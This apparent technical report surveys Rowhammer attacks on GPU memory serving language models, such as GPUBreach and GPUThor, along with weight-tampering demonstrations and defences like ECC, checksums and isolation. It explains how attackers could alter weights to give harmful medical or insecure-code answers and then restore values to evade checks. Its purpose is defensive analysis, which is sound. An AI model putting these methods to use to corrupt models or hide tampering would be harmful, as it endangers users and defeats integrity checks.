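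Two other teams, GDDRHammer and GeForge, independently published similar attacks on 2 April 2026. West reports in *Hackers Can Now Root Your Machine Through Your GPU. No, Really* that they tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and confirmed that the RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 were vulnerable. The RTX 3060 is a consumer gaming card without an ECC setting. The attacks reached the computer's main memory from the GPU and gave the attacker full control of the host.

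GDDRHammer and GeForge require the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that this is the default in BIOS settings. Turning the IOMMU on would therefore block these two attacks on the host, but not *GPUBreach*.

The new attacks also put more people at risk. In 2025, the University of Toronto article stated that Rowhammer on GPUs mainly threatened cloud operators, rather than people with their own cards, because the attack needed a victim on the same GPU. An attacker who can take over the host can benefit even on a machine with no other users, if they can get a program to run there.

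### Why access matters more than a lucky bit

To damage a model directly, an attacker has to get a useful bit of the victim's data stored in a weak memory cell. In a page-table attack, the weak cell only needs to hold part of the attacker's own page table, so the attacker can keep trying without waiting for the victim's data to land in the right place.

| Question | Flipping a bit in the victim's data | Gaining access through a page table |
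|---|---|---|
| What has to lie on the weak cell? | a useful bit of the victim's data | part of the attacker's own page table |
| What can the attacker change? | bits that happen to lie on weak cells | any data in the GPU's memory |
| Can the attacker read other people's data? | not directly | yes |
| Can ECC repair the change to the model? | usually, if it is on | no, once the attacker has access |

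The last row follows from how ECC works. When a program writes to memory normally, the hardware computes new extra bits to match the new value, so a false weight that the attacker writes this way looks as valid as the original. ECC can therefore help only by repairing the initial flip that would have given the attacker access.

Many attacks that looked impractical on real chips become easier if the attacker has access to the memory. SilentStriker, for example, needs 50 bit flips to succeed together, but this attacker could write the 50 new values directly. Most software studies assume that an attacker can flip exactly the bits they choose, which is fairly accurate in this case.

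An attacker with access to the GPU's memory also needs to know less in advance, because they can copy a private model from it, study the copy elsewhere and come back to change the original. The same memory holds the cached prompts and, in newer versions of vLLM, the block table, so the attacker could choose between these and the model depending on their goal. They could also restore the original values afterwards, so that a later comparison with the model file would show no changes.

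The card must still have weak cells that the attacker can use despite ECC and the other protections, and the attacker must still run a program on the card, which API users cannot do.

Failed attempts may also have consequences. Before the attack succeeds, a corrupted entry is likely to point to memory that does not exist or that belongs to another user. The first case could cause an error that the provider might notice, and the second could affect a user the attacker did not mean to target.

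How much an attacker gains from the root shell depends on how the provider separates its customers. The *GPUBreach* experiments concern GPUs attached directly to a host, including hosts where several customers run programs in containers. On those shared hosts, an attacker who controls the operating system can access every customer's programs, perhaps including models on other GPUs in the same machine. A customer who rents a whole virtual machine with its own GPU is usually its administrator already, so a root shell there gives them nothing new. To reach other customers, they would also have to break through the hypervisor.

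### The hardware attack that CNN reported

On 29 October 2026, CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a story about the security company Eclypsium's report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA on the research, which it describes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) as a demonstration that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

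The attack in Eclypsium's report changes a model's weights in memory without using Rowhammer. Providers can check that a model file is genuine before they load it, but Eclypsium says this check does not protect the running copy. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's warning that "a sufficiently privileged component can alter that state" after the normal checks are complete. These components include the operating system, the software built into devices, and the small processors that manage a server.

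*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium on an NVIDIA platform. In the first, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the second, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. According to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

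The report also warns that a subtle change could bias a model towards insecure code, for example with weaker checks of security certificates (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). A programmer who relied on the model might then build the weakness into other software, where it would remain after the provider repaired the model.

The attacker in this study needs far more access than a tenant normally has. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, the attacker needs access to either a data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic, or a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain protections also have to be off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change the code and data in the machine's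 memory.

An intruder in the provider's network, a dishonest employee or someone who tampers with the equipment before delivery might gain the necessary access, but a customer who rents time on a GPU should not be able to. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this kind of attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells products that protect this kind of hardware, but the experts' judgment and NVIDIA's part in the work support the warning.

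For shared services, the study is evidence of what someone could do after gaining write access to a model, but not that a tenant can gain that access. The attacker in *GPUBreach* did gain it through bit flips, but the researchers used it to ruin a model's accuracy and steal data, and did not try to change the answer to a chosen question. Geller reports that Eclypsium regards the host machine as the easiest target. The attacker in *GPUBreach* ended up with a root shell on the host, so a tenant on a vulnerable card might be able to gain write access and then use it as the study did.

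### Attacks on a live commercial service

No published experiment has used Rowhammer to change another customer's answers in a live commercial service. Researchers have good reason not to try, because a stray flip could damage the data of people who never agreed to take part. Instead, they run both the attacker's and the victim's programs on their own machines. The lack of a live demonstration is therefore weak evidence that such an attack is impossible, but it also means that nobody has tested whether an attacker could overcome several of the difficulties.

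An attacker would first have to get onto the same hardware as the victim. Researchers in a laboratory can start both programs on one card, but in a cloud the provider's software decides where each customer's program runs. Suppose a provider has 1,000 shared cards, the victim's model runs on ten of them, and the software assigns customers at random. The attacker would then have a 1% chance of sharing a card with the model on each attempt, and would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. This would be much easier in a cloud with only a few shared cards.

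The card would also need weak memory cells that flip in a way the attacker can use. Lin and colleagues found their eight flips by searching one or two percent of a card's memory, and another card of the same model will have its weak cells in different places. An attacker in a cloud would have to repeat the search on every card while paying for the time, and the provider could observe the unusual GPU use. The provider might also move the attacker's or the victim's program before the search finished.

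A busy service's own memory traffic can also interfere with an attack. Wang and colleagues paused vLLM to avoid this, but an attacker in a real cloud could not pause someone else's server. They tested main memory, and the interference could be greater or smaller on a GPU.

The hardware tested also limits the results. The physical attacks on GPUs described here used GDDR6 cards, and *GPUBreach* left out hardware partitioning and HBM because nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the server GPUs where these are mainly found. The services that run the best-known chatbots depend heavily on such GPUs.

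The companies' responses are hard to interpret. After the *GPUBreach* team reported its attack in November 2025, Google paid a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. Google may have judged that the attack posed little danger to its own cloud, but bounties also depend on which products a company's programme covers.

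## Tests of error correction and other defences

In July 2025, after the first bit-flip attack on a graphics card's memory, NVIDIA urged its customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The advice was right for that attack, but in 2026 a much stronger attack, GPUThor, showed that some flips get past ECC. Other defences check the cached text, the block table or the model for damage, or keep customers from sharing the same memory. Researchers have tested these defences only with simulated flips, or have argued for them from the design of the hardware.

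### One, two and three flips

A toy version of ECC protects four data bits with four check bits. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit group. The hardware sets the bit in position 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 together contain an even number of 1s. The bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, the bit in position 4 for positions 4 to 7, and the bit in position 8 for the whole group. The data 1011 is stored as 01100110.

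When the hardware reads the group, it counts the 1s again. If one bit has flipped, the whole group contains an odd number of 1s. The hardware then finds the position of the flipped bit by adding the numbers of whichever checks failed out of 1, 2 and 4.

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | 1s in the whole group | What the hardware does | Data the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | even | nothing | 1011 |
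| 5 | 1 and 4 | odd | restores position 5 | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | even | reports an error it cannot repair | none it can trust |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1, 2 and 4 | odd | changes position 7 | 1100 |

Three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does. The failed checks add up to 7, so the hardware flips the bit at position 7, which was correct, and records a successful repair. The program receives the wrong data without warning.

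NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its cards use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they caused that GDDR6 cards store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. In the triple flip they found, the card recorded a repair but changed a fourth bit, as in the table's example. Detecting every possible pair of flips among 128 data bits takes nine check bits, one more than a byte holds. Some pairs may therefore also go undetected, unless the real code differs from the inferred one.

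In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that ECC on an RTX A6000 took up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The card keeps the check bits in a separate region of its memory, which reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%.

The eight flips in that study were all in different rows, so ECC would have repaired every one. In its notice about the attack by Lin and colleagues, AMD likewise states that ECC on its GDDR6 cards would repair or report such flips. That holds for one or two flips in a group, but this kind of code cannot reliably detect three.

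### Many more flips than before

GPUThor disturbs memory rows much more intensely than earlier attacks on GPUs. With ECC off, the researchers attacked four memory banks on each of four workstation cards. The table compares the results with those of earlier studies.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
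| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The GPUThor paper's figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips as before compares results from two different cards, an A5000 and an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,200 times as many as the first attack. The A5000 is more vulnerable than the A6000. With ECC off, taking over the host computer with the 2025 method took nearly 22 hours on the A6000 but seven minutes on the A5000. GPUThor needed about a minute on each of the four cards.

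These numbers explain why ECC used to work. A bank of the A6000's memory holds about 8.4 million groups of 16 bytes. If n flips land at random, the expected number of pairs in the same group is about

n² / (2 × 8.4 million).

If flips fall at random, GDDRHammer's 95 flips per bank would put two flips in the same ECC codeword about once in every 1,900 banks, and the whole card has at most 384 banks. GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank would produce about 12 such pairs per bank, close to the 13 per bank it found (53 pairs in four banks). Doubling the number of flips quadruples the expected number of pairs, so the same error-correcting code can go from almost complete protection to frequent failure as flips increase.

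Across all four cards, 387 groups had two flips and two groups had three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

An attacker on a card without ECC also has far more bits to choose from. At GPUThor's rate, the memory holding a language model with 8 billion weights would contain more than a million weak cells on an A6000, compared with a few hundred at most by the 2025 figures. That is still less than one weak cell per 4-kilobyte page, so unwanted flips near a chosen one would remain much rarer than in the DDR4 chips described earlier.

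### GPUThor with ECC switched on

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers change the setting. The takeover experiment with ECC on therefore covered one card, although The Next Web reported that it covered all four. The evidence for the other three comes from tests with ECC off, in which some groups of flips would have been too large for the code to repair.

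The researchers attacked four memory banks on the A6000 for about a day each. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, or about one an hour, and one silent error, in which three flips produced wrong data without a warning. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported one detected error every two hours, based on a single bank.

Each detected error stops every program on the card, and nobody can use the card until someone resets it. A separate study of data-centre GPUs found that recovery takes 0.3 hours on average. At one crash per hour of running, the card would be unusable about 23% of the time. This assumes the attacker can return after every reset, but a provider would probably investigate after the first few. The card also marks itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank, which happened within 18 hours in the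 test.

Lin and colleagues also took over the host computer with ECC on. Their attacker was an ordinary program on a machine with no other customers. It spent four days looking for usable errors, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

One version of the takeover used the silent error and worked even with the IOMMU limiting the card's access to main memory. Another version used errors that ECC had detected, and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable. The card takes up to ten milliseconds to stop running programs after it detects an error, and the attacker's program could still use the corrupted data during that time. This version required the IOMMU to be off and assumed that the attacker had already learned a certain memory address by other means.

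### Two readings of the result

The four banks of the A6000 had about 57,000 bits that could flip with ECC off, but with ECC on, the researchers got one silent error from the same number of banks. If an attacker tried to damage another customer's model directly, ECC would repair nearly every flip, and most of the rest would crash the card. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and describes attacks of this kind as largely theoretical.

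Lin and colleagues conclude instead that ECC is insufficient, because an attacker needs only one usable error to take over the machine. The attacker can then change the model with ordinary writes, which ECC does not prevent.

Both readings are reasonable, because they concern different attackers. ECC makes a tenant's bit flips much less likely to change other people's answers without being noticed, but it does not stop an attacker who can run code on the card for days and wants control of the host.

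The takeover is weaker evidence about a busy shared card, because the attack relied on predicting how the card would assign memory, and other customers' programs would make that harder. The silent error is a single event, so the true frequency of such errors could be several times higher or lower. If one silent error per four banks is typical, an entire A6000 would have about a hundred, but searching all its banks at the same speed would take about a year.

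### NVIDIA's new advice and error monitoring

NVIDIA revised its advice in August 2026. According to OSG, it now advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU rather than rely on ECC alone, and recommends data-centre products where security matters more. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. In the researchers' test, the IOMMU would still have left the attacker with one usable error, down from 27.

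Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in repaired errors. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand repairs and then largely stops increasing. A rise to a few thousand would still be a strong warning if somebody checked the counter. The card's record of replaced memory rows is less useful against silent errors, because only detected errors lead to a replacement.

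Server GPUs may be safer. The researchers produced no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X (a faster relative of GDDR6), or newer-generation GDDR6. Newer server GPUs can also respond to a detected error by stopping only the affected program, so one customer can't easily crash the others. The Next Web mentions reports that a takeover could still work on the A100, a server GPU with HBM. This is an inference from the A100's ECC, which has the same weakness against three flips, and the researchers did not manage to flip a bit on that card.

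A complete fix requires new memory hardware. Chips could use a stronger error-correcting code or the row counters in newer memory standards. Lin and colleagues expect stronger codes to take up more memory and slow it further. In the 2025 study, they also suggest that NVIDIA's driver could vary where it places data, so that an attacker would have to repeat the search for weak cells each time. They did not measure the overhead of doing this.

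### Checksums for cached prompts

Software can check for damage that the hardware misses. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura added about 100 lines of code to vLLM to check prefix blocks. When a block is complete, vLLM copies its contents to the main processor and computes a checksum, a short value that changes if any bit in the block changes. It computes the checksum again whenever a new request matches the block. If the two values differ, vLLM discards the block and the model recomputes it.

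The researchers flipped 120 bits in software, and the check caught every flip before another request used the affected block. It raised no false alarms in that test or in 3,000 requests without a flip. A single flip is practically certain to change the SHA-256 checksum they used, so the test mainly confirms that their code computes and compares checksums at the right times.

The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that is noise. But the test sent one request at a time, on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. Most servers would have to copy each block from the GPU to the main processor. A block for Qwen3-8B takes 2.25 mebibytes (about 2.4 million bytes), and a system prompt of 2,000 tokens fills 125 blocks. Ten new requests a second would then require copying and checking nearly 3 gigabytes a second. Yamamoto and Matsuura accept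 that their measurement is a lower bound, and they suggest computing the checksum on the GPU, though mainly to close gaps in timing.

These gaps exist because vLLM checks a block only at certain moments. If a bit flips just after the check, the requests in that batch read the damaged block. A request already running may keep reading it until its answer is finished. If a bit flips before vLLM computes the first checksum, later checks will find nothing wrong because the checksum matches the damaged data.

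Because the checksum is in main memory, the check, unlike ECC, would reveal even a false value that an attacker had written to GPU memory in the normal way, unless the attacker had also taken over the host.

The vLLM maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Yamamoto and Matsuura later found that most changed answers are still correct, which makes the check less valuable than it seemed in April. It would still prevent a damaged block from spoiling answers for weeks.

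### Salts, recomputation and output checks

Operators can limit the spread of damage without detecting it. Cache salts stop different groups of users from sharing cached blocks, so a bit flip can affect only one group, though anyone in that group can still receive a wrong answer. vLLM's developers introduced salts to prevent users from learning about each other's cached text from response times. Giving each customer a separate salt would change little if every customer already has a different system prompt.

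Recomputing a cached block at regular intervals limits how long the damage lasts. If vLLM recomputed a block after every 1,000 requests, one flip could spoil an average of at most about 38 answers, at the rate that Yamamoto and Matsuura measured for difficult multiple-choice questions. The extra work would be tiny for one popular prompt, but a service with thousands of rarely used prompts would save less from caching. Recomputing also can't stop an attacker from flipping another bit in the new block.

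Providers can check a model's answers for repeated words or other signs of gibberish. This would catch most of the damage from flips in the top exponent bit, but not a fluent answer with one wrong fact.

### Checking the block table

A checksum on cached text does not protect against a wrong entry in the block table, because the text in both users' blocks is intact. The developers of vLLM and Sonar therefore proposed patches that compare each entry with a separate record of the scheduler's assignments and reject the entry if the two differ.

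Wang and colleagues reviewed both patches and tested them with corrupted and correct tables. The patches rejected all the tested corruptions, and normal requests finished as usual. The researchers do not report how many corruptions they tried or how much the checks slow the service. The table is far smaller than one prefix block, but the software must repeat the comparison throughout each answer, so short delays could add up.

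A corrupted entry would pass the check only if the separate record changed in the same way, which a random fault is very unlikely to cause, or if the entry changed between the comparison and its use. The check does not detect flips in the cached values themselves, so a provider that wanted to protect both the entries and the values would also need the checksum.

### Integrity checks for weights and code

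The weights do not change while a service runs, so a provider can compare them with a stored checksum from time to time. Most of the language models in these studies read all their weights for every token they generate. A full check on the GPU might therefore take only about as long as generating one more token, though this is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. It suggests that a provider could run a check every minute without slowing the service much. A flip between two checks would still affect every answer until the next check.

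The program that performs the check is also in memory, so an attacker can flip its bits too. *BITSHIELD*, a paper by Chen, Yuan and colleagues from a security conference in February 2025, gives an example of a single flip that makes a compiled program return early and skip its own checksum test. The researchers designed BitShield to prevent this in compiled image classifiers.

BitShield compares the model's internal behaviour on each picture with its normal behaviour on the training data. It scrambles certain numbers used in the comparison, and the key for unscrambling them is a checksum of the program's code. If a flip changes the code, the key is wrong and the comparison raises an alarm. An attacker can't simply disable the code check, because the behaviour check depends on its result.

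The researchers simulated 7,500 attacks on ten classifiers, using measured rates of weak cells in DDR4 memory. The attackers knew how the defence worked and tried to avoid it. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash. Attacks succeeded 98.75% of the time on unprotected programs and 2.49% on protected ones.

| Outcome with BitShield | 5,000 attacks on code | 2,500 attacks on weights |
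|---|---|---|
| The attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| BitShield raised an alarm | 2,511 | 2,225 |
| Accuracy fell too little | 143 | 0 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |

About half of the attacks on code failed before BitShield had anything to detect. Some of these failures were due to the defence, because the attackers also ruled out bits that would have triggered an alarm. The rest may be due more to the scarcity of weak cells in the simulated memory. Successful attacks on the weights did less damage than usual, leaving an average accuracy of 54% instead of 11%.

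BitShield slowed the programs by 2.5% on average and by 8.2% in the worst case, a classifier with 1,000 categories. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test pictures at its standard setting. It wrongly flagged up to 1.3% of pictures from other datasets.

NeuroPots, which plants decoys in the model, protected the weights better than BitShield did. Chen and colleagues report that it stopped all attacks on the weights in a comparable test. It slowed the model by 3.9% and reduced its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, whereas BitShield did not change the accuracy. Two other defences, DeepAttest and Aegis, stopped 90% and 64% of the attacks. NeuroPots, DeepAttest and Aegis do not protect the code.

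It is unclear how well BitShield would work for a language model. Its overhead rises with the number of categories, and a language model may choose each token from more than 100,000 possibilities. It also needs training data to establish what is normal, and a provider running someone else's open model usually does not have that data.

Simpler methods protect only the most sensitive numbers. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, a thesis on models for small devices, Abumandour (2024) proposes checking that 32-bit weights are within their normal range. This would catch a flip that makes a weight enormous, but not the flips that Guo and colleagues deliberately kept within the normal range.

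In models with 8-bit weights, Abumandour found that 14 flips among the few more precisely stored numbers were enough to reduce one classifier from 85% accuracy to guessing. He therefore stores three copies of each of these numbers and uses the value that at least two copies agree on. If each copy of a bit flips independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

With p at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. The copies took up 8.2% more storage in the worst case and slowed the models by 0.3% on average. An attacker would have to flip the same bit in two copies or attack the ordinary 8-bit weights. The second option matters for language models because Guo and colleagues usually needed only one flip, even without attacking the more precise numbers.

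### Keeping customers apart

The defences so far try to repair or detect a flip. Isolation aims to ensure that an attacker's flips can't reach anyone else's data.

Lin and colleagues expected hardware partitioning to stop their 2025 attack but did not test this. Partitioning cannot protect the four cards in the *GPUThor* study, for which the evidence of weakness is strongest, because they do not offer it.

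Giving each customer a whole GPU is simpler and works with any card. The Hacker News reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a card between customers. But this takes more hardware. Four services that each use a card 20% of the time can share one card, but they need four if each must have its own. The Next Web points out that this would raise the already high price of computing capacity.

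Giving each customer a separate GPU is also not enough if those GPUs are in the same host. GPUThor took over the host from a GPU with only one user, and an attacker with that control might reach programs on the machine's other GPUs. To prevent this, a provider has to give each untrusted customer a whole machine or rely on the hypervisor to contain the attack. Using separate machines also removes the risk from shared main memory.

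Wang and colleagues suggest separating customers more cheaply by running a copy of the serving software for each one. A wrong block-table entry then can't point to another customer's text, because each copy numbers only its own blocks. The provider loses the savings from processing different customers' requests together and from sharing cached prompts, and needs memory for a separate copy of the weights for each customer. Copies on the same card still share memory chips, so this method does not stop one customer's program from flipping bits in another's data.

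Researchers have also designed ways to keep virtual machines apart in a computer's main memory. One of these, Siloz (2023), stores their data in separate regions of the memory chips, so that rows belonging to one virtual machine do not disturb those of another. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that similar methods could also work on GPUs if NVIDIA's driver supported them. These methods protect virtual machines from each other, but they do not protect programs that share a virtual machine.

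### Does confidential computing protect integrity?

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the machine's operator and from other customers. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more entire GPUs to a single protected virtual machine. Lin and colleagues argue that this would prevent their 2025 attack on another customer's data, but they left testing it to later work. The protection comes from not sharing the GPU.

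Encryption, the best-known part of confidential computing, hides data but does not by itself detect changes to it. Systems that encrypt main memory commonly use 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight BF16 weights. Flipping one bit in an encrypted block turns the entire block into random data when the processor reads it. A random BF16 number has an even chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes its magnitude at least 2 and usually enormous. The chance that at least one of the eight weights becomes abnormally large is therefore about 99.6%.

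Encryption would prevent an attacker from making a small, chosen change to the weights, such as a bias towards one brand, but would make it easier to do crude damage, which a provider would be more likely to notice. To detect the flip itself, the memory needs a check value that an attacker cannot forge. Lin and colleagues list several research designs of this kind that they say could prevent GPUThor's takeover.

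### Comparison of the defences

The studies tested these defences separately, so their combined overhead is unknown. Some of them complement each other. ECC repairs most flips before any software reads the data, while a checksum in main memory can reveal changes made through ordinary writes to the GPU. Only isolation also limits attacks that nobody has discovered yet, provided they depend on sharing memory.

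| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC on GDDR6 cards | single flips, and silent damage from most double flips | about 6% of memory and 3–10% of speed | physical attacks on one card |
| IOMMU together with ECC | takeover of the host through detected errors | not measured in these studies | physical attacks on one card, with one way around it |
| Prefix-block checksum | lasting damage to shared prompts | nothing measurable for single requests, probably more on a busy server | 120 simulated flips |
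| Block-table validation | use of another request's text through a wrong entry | not measured | simulated faults in two serving programs |
| Cache salts | spread of damage between groups of users | repeated computation of the same prompt | argument from vLLM's design |
| Regular recomputation | damage that outlasts the chosen interval | one new computation per prompt and interval | argument from vLLM's design |
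| BitShield | most attacks on compiled image classifiers | 2.5% of speed on average | 7,500 simulated attacks |
| Three copies of sensitive numbers | most flips in those numbers | 0.3% of speed and up to 8.2% of storage | simulated flips in small models |
| Hardware partitioning | flips in another customer's part of the GPU | less flexible use of the GPU | argument from the hardware's design |
| A separate machine for each customer | flips in other customers' data and takeover of a shared host | idle hardware | argument from how the attacks work |
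| Separate memory regions for virtual machines | flips from one virtual machine to another | not measured on GPUs | research designs for main memory |
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | flips by other customers on the same GPU | at least one whole GPU per customer | argument from the hardware's design |

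## What real services share and how exposed they are

Most of the attacks above require an untrusted program on the victim's hardware, memory with bits that can be flipped, and error correction that is off or too weak. Cloud providers publish little about how often these conditions occur together. The evidence comes from the providers' instructions for sharing GPUs, a few cards that researchers rented, tests of individual chips, and companies' replies to researchers who reported attacks.

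### Who runs code next to the model

A large provider that serves its own model on whole GPUs has no tenants on them, but it would if it ran other people's code on the same machines. Many chat services now run programs written by users or the model, so their exposure depends partly on whether they run those programs on separate hardware.

GPU rental with time-slicing is the most exposed service, because the attacker and the victim use the same memory chips. The instructions from Google Cloud, AWS and NVIDIA mentioned earlier are for operators who divide cards within their own clusters, so they are evidence that sharing is easy to set up but not that any of these companies puts two strangers on one card. A reseller of GPU time may have many untrusted tenants, while a company that shares cards only among its own programs has none. vLLM also reserves most of a GPU's memory by default, so an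 operator has to change that setting before a second customer's program will fit.

OSG, a research network whose members run jobs for many research groups, told its members to prioritize shared or multi-user GPU systems, GDDR6 cards, and machines on which users can run any GPU program.

Some operators instead use NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one card. *GPUBreach* reports that its takeover does not work when virtual GPUs take turns on a card, because a memory feature the attack needs is then unavailable. The paper describes the Multi-Process Service as exposed, and the exposure of hardware partitioning and confidential computing as unknown.

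Container and serverless platforms run customers' programs on machines the platform manages. The programs usually share an operating system and main memory, but share a GPU only if the platform divides its cards. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in these platforms without flipping bits. In July 2025, The Hacker News reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. A malicious container could use the flaw to break out and run code with higher privileges. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and the security company Wiz warned of the danger to managed AI services.

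Virtual machines on a shared host are ordinary practice in large clouds, and they share main memory even if each has its own GPU.

| Type of service | Can untrusted code run beside the model? | What it would share with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Large model API on dedicated GPUs | no, unless the provider runs users' code there | nothing |
| GPU rental with time-slicing | yes, if the operator admits strangers | GPU memory and usually main memory |
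| Container or serverless platform | yes | main memory, and GPU memory if the platform divides its cards |
| Virtual machines on a shared host | yes, in a separate virtual machine | main memory |

### Cards that have flipped and cards that have not

Researchers have reported bit flips on only a few GPU models. Lin and colleagues rented a range of other cards from cloud providers for the GPUThor study. They attacked one gigabyte of memory on each card at every intensity they had developed, but caused no bit flips.

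| Memory | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | flips |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | flips, in an earlier study |
| GDDR6 | A10 and the laptop version of the RTX 3080 | no flips |
| GDDR6 | L4, L40 and newer workstation cards (the Ada generation) | no flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | no flips |
| HBM2 | A30 | no flips |

A card's memory type and generation do not by themselves determine whether it is vulnerable. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 showed no bit flips, although they have ordinary GDDR6 and belong to the same generation as the four workstation cards that did. The researchers suggest that these two cards' chips may have different built-in defences, or may not be vulnerable at all.

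The A10 and the L4 matter because they are data-centre cards, made for commercial services. The four vulnerable workstation cards have between 16 and 48 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion weights in BF16 would fill an A4000, leaving no room for a KV cache. An A6000 could run it comfortably, but the largest models need far more memory than any of these cards has. The known weaknesses in GPU memory therefore mainly affect services that run small or medium-sized models on cheaper cards.

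Other manufacturers' cards are largely untested. In December 2025, AMD responded to the first GPU attack by Lin and colleagues with a notice listing its products that use GDDR6, from gaming to workstation cards. AMD recommends ECC but reports no flips on any of them.

### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

The one-gigabyte tests are good evidence that the current version of GPUThor does not work well on those cards, since the same amount of memory produced almost 73,000 flips on the least vulnerable of the four workstation cards.

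They are much weaker evidence that the cards are safe. Suppose that weak cells are scattered at random, with an average of m per gigabyte. The chance of finding none in one gigabyte is

e^(−m).

If a card averages three flips per gigabyte, a test of one gigabyte has about a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none therefore does not rule out that rate, which would mean about 70 flips on a 24-gigabyte A10. The first bit-flip attack on a graphics card found only eight, and one was enough to ruin an image classifier.

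A more important reason for caution is that the number of flips found depends on the attack method. Until 2025, anyone who attacked an A6000 would have found no flips and might have concluded that graphics memory was immune. The first successful method then produced a handful, and about a year later a better one produced thousands of times as many per gigabyte on the same GPU model. Even the approach behind GPUThor had looked unpromising, because GDDRHammer tried a version of it and got more flips from a simpler method.

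Error correction can also hide flips from a tester. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips repair single errors internally, so a program may read correct data from failing cells. Lin and colleagues note that this repair makes errors less visible but does not protect against several flips at once.

Tests outside GPUs show that bits in HBM chips can be flipped. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), Ataberk Olgun and colleagues attacked an HBM2 chip on a laboratory board that gave them direct control of the memory. They caused many flips, and some parts of the chip were much more vulnerable than others. They also discovered an undocumented defence that the chip activates during its regular refreshes. A tenant's program on a GPU cannot switch off refreshes or address the chip directly, so the experiment does not prove that an attack on an HBM GPU would succeed. But because the memory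 cells are vulnerable, the safety of such GPUs depends on the defence and the speed of access.

According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA's July 2025 advice to turn on ECC covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from seven product families, including Hopper and Blackwell. Researchers had shown flips on only one model at the time. The advice was a precaution, not evidence that the other products are vulnerable.

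### Main memory

The evidence on main memory is broader because researchers have studied it for more than a decade. The largest survey is *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), by Martin Heckel and colleagues, who collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Their automatic test produced bit flips in 12.5% of those sets.

This figure probably underestimates how many computers are vulnerable. In about half of the tests without flips, the software failed at a preparatory step and never carried out a proper attack. A skilled attacker who adapted the method to one machine would do better. But the computers came from volunteers, so they are not a random sample and may have little in common with data-centre servers.

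Servers usually have ECC in their main memory, which many desktop computers lack. GPUThor overcame the same kind of protection on a graphics card, and ECC in main memory has similar limits. Lin and colleagues list successful attacks on DDR3 and DDR4 modules with ECC, and on DDR5 chips with internal error correction. An attack on a model's program code or on a block table in a server's main memory is therefore possible in principle, but it would be harder than the published demonstrations on desktop computers.

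### Rented cards with error correction off

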